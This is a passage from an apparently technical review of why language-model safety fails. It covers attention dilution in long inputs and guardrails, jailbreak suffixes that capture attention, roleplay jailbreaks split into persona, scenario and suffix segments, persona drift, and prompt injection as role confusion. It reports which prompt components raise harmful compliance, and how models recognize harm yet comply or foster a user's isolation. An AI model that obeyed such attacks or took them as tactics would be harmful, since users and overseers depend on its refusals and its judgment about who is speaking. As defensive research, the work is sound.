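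*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all attention scores stay between fixed limits m and M, no token's weight in an input of n tokens can exceed e^(M − m)/n, so every weight shrinks toward zero as the input grows. Such limits exist for any head that attends to the whole input in a model with a finite vocabulary.

A single strong competitor can also reduce the request's weight as much as many weak ones. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate route to failure. In the example with 250 competitors, adding one token with the same score as the request lowers the request's weight from 37% to 27%, as much as adding about 148 ordinary tokens would. Longer inputs make both routes more likely, because they contain more competitors and the highest of many scores tends to be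 higher than the highest of a few.

Dividing all the scores by a number below one, called a temperature, sharpens attention. A temperature of 0.5 doubles a to 10 and brings the weight at n = 32,000 back up to 41%. Sharpening also gives more weight to a competitor that scores higher than the request.

### Why a small weight need not mean failure

The theorem describes what happens as the input grows without limit, and the worked example assumes that all the other tokens get the same score. But a trained model can give filler very low scores, and some of its many attention heads may keep most of their weight on the request.

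The output of attention also depends on each token's vector, which is multiplied by the token's weight and added to the others. Vectors that point in unrelated directions largely cancel out. If all the vectors have the same length and the filler's directions are random, the filler's combined contribution grows only with the square root of n. The request then contributes e^a/√n times as much as all the filler together. This ratio is 9.4 at n = 250 and still 0.83 at n = 32,000, where the request has less than half a percent of the weight. Real text is not random, so the cancellation will be less complete, but the example shows why attention weights alone do not explain an output.

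Attention weights also don't show where information originally came from. Tracing studies of refusal suggest that by the middle layers, the vector at a later token may already contain information about the request. A head that puts little weight on the request's own tokens could still get that information from the later token. Low attention to the request in a late layer may mean that the model hasn't picked up the request, or that earlier layers have already copied the relevant information to later tokens.

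### Filler, rivals and length

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested how much attention a model can lose before its answers get worse. Five small open models had to find a four-digit code in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Liu filled the rest of the input either with neutral text, such as random words, or with sentences in the same format. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. With same-format sentences, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

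Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate when there were no such sentences and 25% to 52% accurate when there was at least one.

Liu also measured attention to the correct sentence, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short prompt. This attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much each model's performance dropped, while the logarithm of the input's length explained 2% to 8%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, performance barely changed until the attention weight on the sentence fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. Liu estimated that the model could lose about half the attention it gave the sentence in a short prompt before it began to fail.

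The conflicts make these results harder to interpret. If a text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. Attention to the "correct" sentence would fall as the model also attended to the alternatives, so the fall could result from the ambiguity rather than cause the error. In inputs without conflicts, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu did not intervene on attention and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

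*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence that length can hurt performance without any competition for attention. The researchers put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler in between. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy in answering fell by 24.2%. Models also did worse when the researchers masked the filler so that it could receive no attention.

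Liu reproduced the effect of hidden filler in two other models, whose scores on the same kind of multiple-choice questions fell by 11 to 18 points. But hidden filler also lowered the small Qwen model's score by 46 points in the code-finding task, where the same filler did not lower it when visible. Hiding the filler leaves a gap of thousands of positions between one visible token and the next. Such gaps do not occur in training, and the gap itself may cause some of the drop. Visible neutral text lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by only 1.6 points at 4,096 tokens, but Liu did not test longer text, so length alone may still impair reasoning.

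### Safety filters that read long inputs

*LongGuard*, published in August 2026, provides the most thorough evidence on dilution in a safety setting. It tests guardrails, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. The researchers inserted short unsafe passages into Wikipedia text that several guardrails had cleared as harmless, producing inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. Averaged over 15 guardrails, recall (the share of unsafe inputs flagged) fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest. Accuracy on safe passages changed by only about one point on average.

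Adding Wikipedia text lengthens the input and makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, the researchers also tested inputs filled entirely with repetitions of the unsafe passage. Recall on these fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a drop of about 18 points, compared with 51 points with Wikipedia filler. They conclude from this that dilution causes most of the loss in recall.

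But a guardrail given 320 copies of a 100-word threat also has 320 chances to detect it, so the 18 points may understate the effect of length. No choice of passages and filler can fully isolate that effect. The unsafe share is the amount of unsafe text divided by the total length, so changing any one of these three quantities changes at least one of the others.

Word count alone does not explain some of the results. Recall was higher when the unsafe passage was at the beginning or end of the input than in the middle. In 16,000-word prompts the gap was 31 points, although the unsafe share was the same. Filler on the same topic as the passage raised recall by about 2 to 4 points compared with unrelated filler, whereas in Liu's task similar text reduced performance, possibly because a harmless paragraph on a related topic does not offer a competing answer to whether the input contains anything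 unsafe.

The guardrails also differed greatly. WildGuard's recall fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while the recall of a guardrail based on OpenAI's gpt-oss fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. At the longest length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs were not readable verdicts and the study counted them as errors, so not all of its decline was misjudgment.

### Attention inside the filters

The researchers measured attention from the last token before the verdict in six of the guardrails, averaging over all heads and layers. With Wikipedia filler, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest length to the longest. The weight in the worked example above falls about 81-fold over a similar range, so the example overstates how fast average attention declines in these models.

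The gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank with length. Attention, this gap and recall remained correlated with one another after the researchers controlled for length, with coefficients from 0.56 to 0.83. The correlations come from 48 data points across only six models, and in the paper's appendix, the researchers describe them as evidence of "mediation consistency, not strict causality".

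Attention dilution cannot explain the 18-point fall in recall under repetition, because attention to unsafe text rose as those inputs got longer. The researchers write elsewhere that repetition caused no drop in recall, which contradicts the 18-point figure unless the six guardrails whose internals they examined behave differently from the full set.

The researchers also hid parts of the input to test their effect. On Wikipedia-filled inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guardrails flagged 47.8% of the unsafe cases. This rose to 70.2% when the researchers hid the filler, and fell to 24.0% when they instead hid the unsafe passage and left an equal amount of filler visible. The unsafe passage clearly matters, although the guardrails still flagged some inputs when it was hidden.

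For a more specific test, the researchers chose the 5% of heads that most consistently favored the unsafe passage over the filler. They multiplied the last token's attention to the passage in these heads by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall very slightly.

This is good evidence that attention to the passage affects the verdict, but the effect is small. Before rescaling, the largest boost exceeded the average loss of attention, yet it recovered only 28% of what hiding the filler recovered. Attention dilution may be a minor part of the failure, or it may cause harm before the last token, as the model reads the passage and the text after it, so that a boost at the last token comes too late.

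Another result from the study gives some support to the idea of earlier damage. The researchers sharpened selected heads at every token by lowering their temperature, without telling the model which passage was unsafe. At 32,000 words, the best setting raised the average F1 score, which combines recall with precision, from 40.2 to 56.2. This gain can't be compared directly with the one from the boost at the last token, because the best setting used twice as many heads and performance was measured with a different score.

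Splitting the input into short chunks, and flagging the whole input if any chunk looked unsafe, raised the average score over five benchmarks by 22 points, compared with 13 for sharpening. It also raised the false alarm rate on the main benchmark from 16.9% to 29.4%. Chunking reverses input dilution and should help whatever the internal cause, so its success is not evidence for the attention account over others.

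A chat assistant may behave differently from a guardrail. A guardrail gives a verdict on a whole text, and developers have trained most guardrails on short texts. An assistant has to find the request in order to answer it, which may make the request harder to dilute. However, the attention heads that favored unsafe passages in the guardrails largely overlapped with those in the general-purpose models that developers had built the guardrails from. Similar dilution in chat assistants is therefore plausible, but *LongGuard* does not test whether it makes them comply with harmful requests.

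### Short attacks that draw attention away

Attention to a request can also fall without a long prompt. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured how much attention the last input token gives to a harmful request during an attack, divided by how much it gives to the same request alone. An algorithm optimized a suffix that was always 60 tokens long, so input dilution stayed constant. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across heads still fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during optimization. Three other models showed the same pattern.

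For other kinds of attack, the researchers replaced part of a finished attack with the placeholder "x". The more of the original text they left in, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. But a row of x's is a weak control, because almost any meaningful text would probably draw more attention, whether or not it helped an attack. Harmless prose of the same length would have been a better comparison.

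Hu, Chen and Ho then lowered the temperature of attention over the user's whole prompt. On attacks that had all succeeded before, the average success rate fell to 51%. Some of this drop may be a selection effect, since the models sampled their replies and an attack that worked once could fail on a rerun. In a fairer test, they optimized new suffixes against each temperature setting, and the average success rate fell from 42% to 23% at the lowest temperature.

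Sharpening seems to weaken these attacks, and the researchers give two possible reasons. If the request has the highest attention scores, sharpening shifts attention back to it and the model refuses. If the attack text has the highest scores, sharpening may shift attention even further from the request, so the model writes something harmless. A lower attack success rate fits both explanations, and only measuring attention after sharpening could distinguish them.

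Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used better controls. They compared optimized suffixes with random words, trivia, style instructions and handwritten attacks, all about 20 tokens long. They also measured what each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output, taking the vectors into account as well as the weights. If y is the total attention output at the last token of the prompt, summed over heads, the contribution of a stretch of text is

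(Σ a_i v_i over that text) · y / (y · y)

The contributions of all the tokens sum to one. The clearest evidence of capture comes from the upper half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, where optimized suffixes of only 20 tokens contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds of suffix, and the harmful request's contribution nearly disappeared.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this route in several ways. When they stopped the template tokens at the end of the prompt from attending to the suffix, nearly every attack failed. Copying the attention output at those template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most failed attacks succeed. They also took the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens and cut them to a tenth of their size. This lowered attack success from 60% to between 9% and 24% in three models, with only small losses on ordinary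 tasks. Selection is unlikely to explain these results, because the models always chose the most probable token and the test set included attacks that had failed.

These experiments show that the suffix acts through the template tokens, but not that it works by crowding out the request. The suffix might instead add something of its own, such as a push toward agreement, which blocking the suffix would also remove. A researcher could test whether crowding out matters by restoring the request's contribution while leaving the suffix's in place. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution and left its relation to known directions, such as the refusal direction, for later work.

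A large contribution also does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one layer, but the same tendency appeared among attempts the model refused.

### Dilution by the model's own reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Wu, Xiong and colleagues argue in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (September 2026) that this reasoning dilutes attention to the user's prompt. Every reasoning token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, and the method many models use to encode position also tends to lower the scores of distant tokens. As the reasoning grows without limit, the weight on the prompt goes to zero. Wu and colleagues call dilution "a structural inevitability". They also show that attention to the prompt falls as the reasoning gets longer.

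The derivation gives a limit for the attention weights, which does not imply a loss of safety. A model's reasoning often restates the request, so the model may be able to recognize the harm from that restatement even when it pays little attention to the original words. Wu and colleagues describe the model as having a fixed attention capacity, but this means only that the weights sum to one, which is true for prompts of any length.

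The measured refusal rates only partly fit dilution. Without an attack, three models refused every harmful request with reasoning turned off and at least 99.6% with it on. Under one attack, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 92% without reasoning to 57% with it. However, turning reasoning on changes more than the length of the text. A model that complies also usually writes more than one that refuses, so longer output may be a result of the failure.

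In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues added a prompt that elicits reasoning and counted the tokens each model generated. Most models generated only about 250 to 280 tokens in response to harmful requests without an attack, so the high refusal rates there provide little evidence about long reasoning. The number of extra tokens generated under attack also did not track the drop in refusal rate. Llama 2 7B wrote an average of 144 more tokens under one attack and its refusal rate fell by 44 points, while Qwen3-14B wrote 508 more tokens under another attack and its refusal rate fell by 2 points.

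If dilution of the prompt is the cause, repeating the prompt after the reasoning should help. Doing so raised Qwen3-8B's average refusal rate under three attacks from 56.8% to 61.8%, which recovers about 28% of the drop caused by turning on reasoning. A fixed reminder to check for safety did slightly better, at 63.6%, but this comparison puts the dilution explanation at a disadvantage because repeating the prompt also repeats the attack. On math and logic problems with distracting text, repeating the prompt improved accuracy by about 3 points, while the safety reminder slightly reduced it. Repetition therefore seems to restore something about the original task.

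### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some long attacks consist of many invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Hu, Chen and Ho say these attacks work through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. On this account, the model complies because it has attended to the examples and continues their pattern.

The in-context learning and dilution explanations both predict that more examples will produce more failures. Both also predict less attention to the final request, because a model has to attend to examples to learn from them. The drop in attention that Hu, Chen and Ho measured under this kind of attack therefore does not favor either explanation.

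Guardrails also missed many of these prompts when they were long. In *LongGuard*, the average recall of six guardrails fell from 93.3% to 39.4% as the prompts grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 words. Dilution by harmless text probably doesn't explain the drop, because the added dialogues were also harmful. One guardrail, YuFeng-XGuard, gave no valid verdict in 88.1% of cases, which *LongGuard* attributes to the examples taking over its output. Splitting the prompts into chunks raised recall to 100% for all six guardrails.

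A tester with only chat access could compare the two accounts by keeping the prompt's length fixed and changing what its examples show. If only length matters, examples of compliance, refusal and harmless answers should all weaken refusal about equally. If the model learns from the examples, those of compliance should weaken refusal the most and those of refusal should strengthen it. Wang and colleagues ran a small version of this test, comparing ordinary examples with examples of refusals, and the results differed between models.

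If compliant examples caused far more failures than the others, length could not be the main cause. But even that result would not rule out capture, because the examples might still work by drawing attention away from the request.

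## Role assimilation: what it could mean and what has been measured

When a model answers a harmful request only after the prompt tells it to act as someone else, red-teamers sometimes say that it "assimilated" the role. The term suggests that the model took on the character's willingness to help, but it could also describe several other things, partly because "role" can mean either a character the model plays or a position in the conversation, such as system, user or assistant.

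| Reading | What it claims | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Persona drift** | The model moves away from its default assistant character | Holding the model near its default reduces harm, even though the prompt still assigns the role |
| **Lost recognition** | The model no longer registers that the request is harmful | The internal harm signal drops at the request |
| **Recognition without refusal** | The model registers the harm, but this no longer leads it to refuse | The harm signal stays at the request and weakens where the reply begins, and restoring it there brings back refusal |
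| **Mistaken speaker** | The model treats untrusted text as if it came from a trusted source | Failures depend on how closely the text resembles the trusted source |

All four can produce the same harmful reply, and some can be true together. For example, a model might drift away from its default character and therefore stop acting on the harm it recognizes.

### Drift from the default persona

*The Assistant Axis* provides a direct measure of how far a model is from its usual character. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, which ranged from consultant to ghost. Five versions of the instructions for each role gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies by how fully they stayed in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the reply tokens. They then calculated

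Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation over fully played roles

The dot product of an activation with this vector measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment. The main direction along which the roles differ from one another, computed separately without the default assistant, is similar to this vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

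The researchers next simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted where the next reply would lie (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted how far it would move from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The model's position seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, which does not fit well with the idea of a character gradually absorbing the model. However, users' messages also change as a conversation goes on.

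To test whether drift predicts harm, the researchers put models into a role with a harmless first question, using 2,750 different openings, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role also matters, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

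Correlations like these could arise even if drift caused nothing, so the researchers also changed the models' activations directly. They used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a persona. These prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Pushing activations toward the assistant end significantly lowered the rate, and pushing them the other way raised it slightly. Models pushed toward the assistant end mostly still engaged with the question but redirected their answers toward something harmless.

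A gentler version of this intervention, activation capping, only acts when the model strays too far. With v as the axis and τ as the lowest allowed position, it replaces each activation h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length one and τ is 5, capping moves an activation at position 2 along v up to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold after trying many settings on these same tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts.

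The result matches the prediction for persona drift, since harmful replies became less common even though the prompt still assigned the role. But about 40% of the harmful replies remained. The assistant end of the axis also seems to include harmlessness, so capping may make a model more cautious directly rather than by restoring its character.

In one case study, the prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. With capping, Qwen was still willing to play the part, but it declined the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Qwen could therefore play the character without doing harm, which is a problem for the simplest version of role assimilation.

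### How much of a role a model takes on

Other work also suggests models adopt roles only partially. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested models on characters across the moral spectrum and found that they portray villains less faithfully, especially when the role calls for deceit, manipulation or selfishness. *RoleCDE* (2026) put role-playing models in dilemmas where a character's values conflict with ordinary morality. The models usually followed ordinary morality, even when the prompt explicitly assigned the role.

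Both results count against the idea that accepting a role makes a model take on the character's values. They don't show that role prompts are safe, because a model can play a villain unconvincingly and still provide dangerous instructions when a prompt presents them as part of a job.

A role can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) used social roles such as mother and judge, and reports that unsafe outputs from DeepSeek-V3 on one benchmark fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also had critics in assigned roles review and refine the replies, so the main model's role may account for only part of the drop. Even so, if a tester finds that adding a role increases failures, that finding applies to the role and wording tested, and other roles may have a different effect.

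### Taking a roleplay prompt apart

Roleplay prompts usually do more than assign a character. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided four such prompts into three segments. The persona segment gives the model an identity and an assignment, the scenario segment introduces the request as part of a situation, and the suffix gives the task, rules and output instructions. The researchers tested all eight combinations of keeping or removing each segment, without changing the wording or order of the remaining text.

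They took harmful requests from two public benchmarks and wrote a benign counterpart for each, matching its topic, form and the kind of output requested. Comparing the requests in each pair should therefore mostly isolate the effect of the harmful aim. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models complied with, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| | No persona | With persona |
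|---|---|---|
| **Request alone** | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| **With scenario** | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| **With suffix** | 26.4% | 50.9% |
| **With scenario and suffix** | 65.8% | 80.2% |

The persona added only about 4 points to a plain request, but about 31 when the scenario was already there.

The scenario and suffix together account for 52 of the 66 points that the whole prompt added, so most of the effect did not need the persona. This is evidence against attributing the effect mainly to the assigned character, though a scenario can imply a role without naming one.

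The study also calculated the interaction between scenario and suffix, this time including a fourth model, Qwen3 14B. The interaction was +35 points without the persona (95% interval, 33 to 37) and −9 points with it (−11 to −7). With the persona present, either segment alone brings compliance to about half, which leaves less for the combination to add. The negative figure therefore probably does not mean that the two segments interfere with each other.

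These intervals cover sampling error but not mistakes by the judge, which marked about 16% of the replies as uncertain. Under the worst-case labeling of those replies and of the ones classed as neither refusal nor harmful compliance, either interaction could change sign. Even then, adding the scenario to prompts with the suffix would increase compliance, and so would adding the suffix to prompts with the scenario.

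Refusal rates alone don't show how often harmful compliance occurs, because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful compliance. The refusal rate was 23.6% with persona plus scenario and 23.7% with scenario plus suffix, but the rate of harmful compliance was 50.5% with the first and 65.8% with the second.

An outside tester could run all of this through an API, because it requires only prompts and replies. The results would show which segments matter and in which combinations, but not whether a model that complied still represented the prompt as harmful.

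### Harm at the request and at the reply

To find that out, Chowdhury and colleagues needed the models' weights. They measured activations at two places, on the tokens of the request and on the template tokens that open the reply. At each place they took the difference between the harmful and benign averages, as in the search for a refusal direction. If r is this difference for plain requests and δ is the difference for the same requests inside a roleplay prompt, the score is

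(δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the roleplay prompt preserved the difference along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. If r = (4, 0) and δ = (1, 3), the score is 4/16, or 0.25. The difference is still about four-fifths of its original length, but most of it points in another direction. A low score can therefore mean that the difference changed direction, shrank, or both.

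The researchers call the score at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score at the start of the reply "refusal transfer". They took requests that models refused when asked plainly, and separated those the models complied with under the roleplay prompt from those they still refused. The figures below are from late layers on one benchmark, and cover the three models that had requests in both groups.

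| | Score at the request | Score at the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Roleplay removed the refusal** | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| **Model still refused** | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

The harm-recognition score at the request was about the same whether or not the model went on to refuse. If these prompts worked by hiding the harm, the score should have been lower when the prompts succeeded. This is the best evidence in the study against the explanation that the model failed to recognize the harm.

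The score at the start of the reply did differ. It declined mostly because the difference between harmful and benign requests shrank, to between 17% and 29% of its usual length when the roleplay prompt removed the refusal. The second benchmark showed the same pattern, and the gap between the two rows persisted when the researchers left out prompts with few remaining refusals.

The weak score is harder to interpret. Models still refused some requests at scores below 0.3, so losing most of the difference is not enough by itself to stop a model from refusing. The drop may also partly reflect that the model is about to comply, as with the refusal signal in other jailbreaks.

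The benign requests may contribute too. In the later experiments, models given the scenario and suffix wrote unrequested unsafe content in response to 32% to 43% of benign requests. By the end of such a prompt, a benign request may resemble a harmful one, which would also shrink the difference between them. Chowdhury and colleagues also found flaws in two of their benign counterparts, but excluding them hardly changed the later results.

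The high score at the request is partly expected, because the suffix comes after the request and cannot change the activations there. But the persona and part of the scenario come before the request and could have changed them.

In these measurements, the plain prompts for Llama and Qwen also included a standard system message that the roleplay prompts lacked. Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11, so the missing message is unlikely to explain it.

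### Restoring refusal from inside

If recognition no longer leads to refusal, restoring the lost difference at the start of the reply should bring refusals back. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding a multiple of r − δ to the activations there, one layer at a time, without changing the prompt. The best settings raised the refusal rate to 100% for several combinations of model and prompt. When the researchers instead removed or reversed the r direction in plain harmful requests, models failed to refuse up to 96.8% of them.

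This shows that activations at the start of the reply can control refusal. It is weaker evidence that the roleplay prompt removed refusals by shrinking this particular difference. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best settings added 1.5 to 3 times the measured difference, more than the prompt had taken away. The researchers also calculated the difference from the same requests they tested it on, and describe this part of the work as exploratory. In Qwen3, where they tried every layer but only one strength, the repair raised refusal by 99 points under one roleplay prompt and by 0.2 points under another.

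For a stricter test, they calculated directions from one set of requests and applied them to another. In prompts without a persona, they shifted the model's activations toward their average when the scenario was missing. Harmful compliance fell by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, but refusals of benign requests rose by 34 points for Llama and 87 points for Gemma. The edit made the models refuse more in general and did not restore their ability to reliably tell harmful requests from benign ones.

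In Llama, the researchers traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in a single layer. When they replaced those heads' outputs with the outputs from a prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56 points (95% interval, 50 to 63). Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. Putting the three heads' outputs from the scenario prompt into a prompt without the scenario raised compliance by only about 20 points. The heads therefore seem necessary for much of the scenario's effect but able to produce only part of it alone. The test used 258 requests set aside for the purpose, but at least 230 had already appeared in earlier analyses of the same model, so the test was not fully independent.

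What these heads compute is still unclear. The researchers suspected that they respond to whether the prompt is an instruction to carry out an activity or to analyze it. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two kinds of prompt changed compliance, but so did swapping them between two wordings of the instruction to analyze. The heads might be responding to the wording instead.

### Mistaking who is speaking

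In the failures discussed so far, a user gives the model a character to play. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text from an untrusted source, such as a web page. Here, "role" refers to who is speaking to the model. A model should obey its user and treat a web page as information, so it can fail by treating the page's text as if it came from the user.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to measure this. Each role in an ordinary conversation has its own tags and its own style, so a probe trained on such conversations could learn to recognize either. The researchers therefore placed the same passages of ordinary web text inside the tags of five different roles and trained a linear classifier to tell from each token's activation which tags surrounded the token. Because the words were identical across roles, the classifier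 could learn only from the effect of the tags.

They then applied the probes, which had learned only from tags, to conversations in which style and tags did not match. The probes responded mainly to style. In four open models, text written by users still scored 76% to 88% as user text inside the tags for tool output. In a conversation about gardening, passages written in one role scored 85% for that role with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags.

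In the next experiment, attacks in which untrusted text imitated a trusted role succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the text to remove the role's characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%, and the average probe score for the imitated role fell from 79% to 29%.

The drop from 61% to 10% is strong evidence that the style of the input text affects whether the attack works. This evidence does not depend on the probes. An outside tester could run the same comparison through an API, which was the researchers' only access to several commercial models they tested. But rewriting a passage changes many things at once, and some of them may affect the attack for reasons unrelated to who seems to be speaking.

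The researchers meant the probe scores to establish the internal step. When they sorted 626 attempts by score, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But these attempts include both the original and the rewritten texts, so part of the rise reflects the difference between the two versions.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to follow a command on a web page. They kept the command the same and varied only the text that framed it, then scored how strongly the command itself registered as coming from the user. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The score also predicted success among attempts that claimed the same role, so it carried information beyond that claim.

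In both experiments, the researchers changed the text and observed the activations. The text could have affected the probe score and the model's obedience independently. To show that the internal role signal causes the failure, they would need to change that signal while keeping the text the same, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with the activation difference between harmful and benign requests.

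Ye and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations contain no boundary between roles, but their probes cannot show this. The probe's output always sums to 100% across the roles it was trained on, so it cannot show that a passage has the tags of one role and the style of another. Tags must also leave some trace in the activations, or the researchers could not have trained the probe. A model might keep correct information about the source in a part of its activations that the probe does not measure, and fail to use it.

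Some failures that red-teamers blame on long context may have an additional cause. Models tend to follow developers' instructions in a system prompt less reliably as the prompt gets longer. In the probe measurements, text was less system-like the later it appeared, and inserting more system tags did not help. Late instructions may therefore be weak because the model does not treat them as coming from the developer, and not only because other text competes for attention.

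### The role probes under matched conditions

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) reassessed role probes and four other internal methods of detecting prompt injections. A detector can seem to work because the attacks and the harmless texts have different formats, so Gupta and Tembey put 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts into the same template, with a marked boundary between the user's task and the outside content. They tested a Qwen and a Gemma model and scored successful and unsuccessful attacks separately.

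| | Successful attacks vs. benign text | Unsuccessful attacks vs. benign text |
|---|---|---|
| **Role probe, Qwen** | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| **Role probe, Gemma** | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| **Attention to untrusted text, Qwen** | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| **Attention to untrusted text, Gemma** | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. The role probe separated successful attacks from benign text better than it separated unsuccessful ones, as we would expect if an attack is helped when the model mistakes who is speaking. But the gap was small in Gemma, and in both models the probe did worse on successful attacks than a measure of how far attention moves from the user's task to the untrusted text.

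A detector trained to recognize injections showed the opposite pattern. In Qwen, its AUC was 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones. Perhaps the attacks that are easiest to recognize are also easiest to resist. An internal sign that an attack is present therefore does not show that the attack has taken control of the model.

The reassessment does not directly replicate the earlier study. Gupta and Tembey measured how system-like the untrusted text was, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured how much it resembled the other roles that their attacks imitated. Gupta and Tembey also put the untrusted text in a user message instead of a tool's output. They call their version exploratory.

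The choice of attacks may have made the role probe's results look somewhat stronger. The researchers reworded some failed attacks to make the embedded instruction sound more authoritative, and kept the versions that then succeeded. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but 7% of those on Qwen. The gap between successful and unsuccessful attacks was larger in Qwen, so the added authority is unlikely to be the main explanation.

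### Which failures each reading fits

When a roleplay prompt leaves a harmful request in plain view, the best-supported reading is that the model recognizes the harm but does not refuse. The scores at the request and at the reply agree with Chua and colleagues' finding that the harm signal persisted under persona attacks but the refusal signal did not. In a study by Qin and colleagues (2026), cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, role-playing models acknowledged the safety risk in their generated reasoning and still complied with harmful requests.

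Lost recognition is a poor explanation for these prompts, but it could be the right one for others. A role prompt may also reword the request or disguise it as code, and Chua and colleagues found that both changes suppress the harm signal before the reply begins. A red-teamer who labels all such prompts "roleplay" would be grouping two different failures together.

Persona drift is most convincing as an explanation when the user requests nothing that the model should refuse. In one simulated conversation from *The Assistant Axis*, a distressed user withdrew from other people, and Qwen encouraged the withdrawal and promised to be with the user forever. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen remained supportive but encouraged the user to connect with other people.

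The mistaken-speaker reading explains why style matters so much in prompt injections, but it may not be the whole explanation. Gupta and Tembey describe a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which a Qwen model encountered an injection and an internal probe flagged it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognized the risk but did not defend against it. This could be another case of recognition without refusal. But a model can also notice that an instruction is risky while wrongly attributing it to the user, so the result does not rule out a mistaken speaker.

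The main open question is whether drift causes models to stop refusing under roleplay prompts. Researchers could test this by running Chowdhury and colleagues' eight combinations with and without activation capping. If the persona segment works through drift, capping should remove most of the 31 points that the persona adds to a scenario, but a much smaller share of the 52 points that the scenario and suffix add without any persona. If capping reduced both by about the same proportion, it would more likely be making the model more cautious in general.

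## Models' own explanations of why they failed

After a jailbreak or a strange reply, a red-teamer can ask the model which weakness the prompt exploited. The model will usually give a fluent answer, and the red-teamer may use a mechanism label from that answer in the write-up. In the DeepSeek test described earlier, the author similarly treated the model's statement that it could not define the user as proof of an internal limit.

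People are also unreliable when they explain their own thinking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments, described by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. A model can give three kinds of reports about itself, and each needs a different check.

| Testimony | When the model writes it | What would make it evidence |
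|---|---|---|
| **Explanation after the fact** | In a new turn, after the failure | It predicts how edits to the prompt change the behavior, and does so better than an outsider who has read the same transcript |
| **Reasoning text** | Before the answer | It mentions causes that experimenters planted, and the answer changes when they alter the text |
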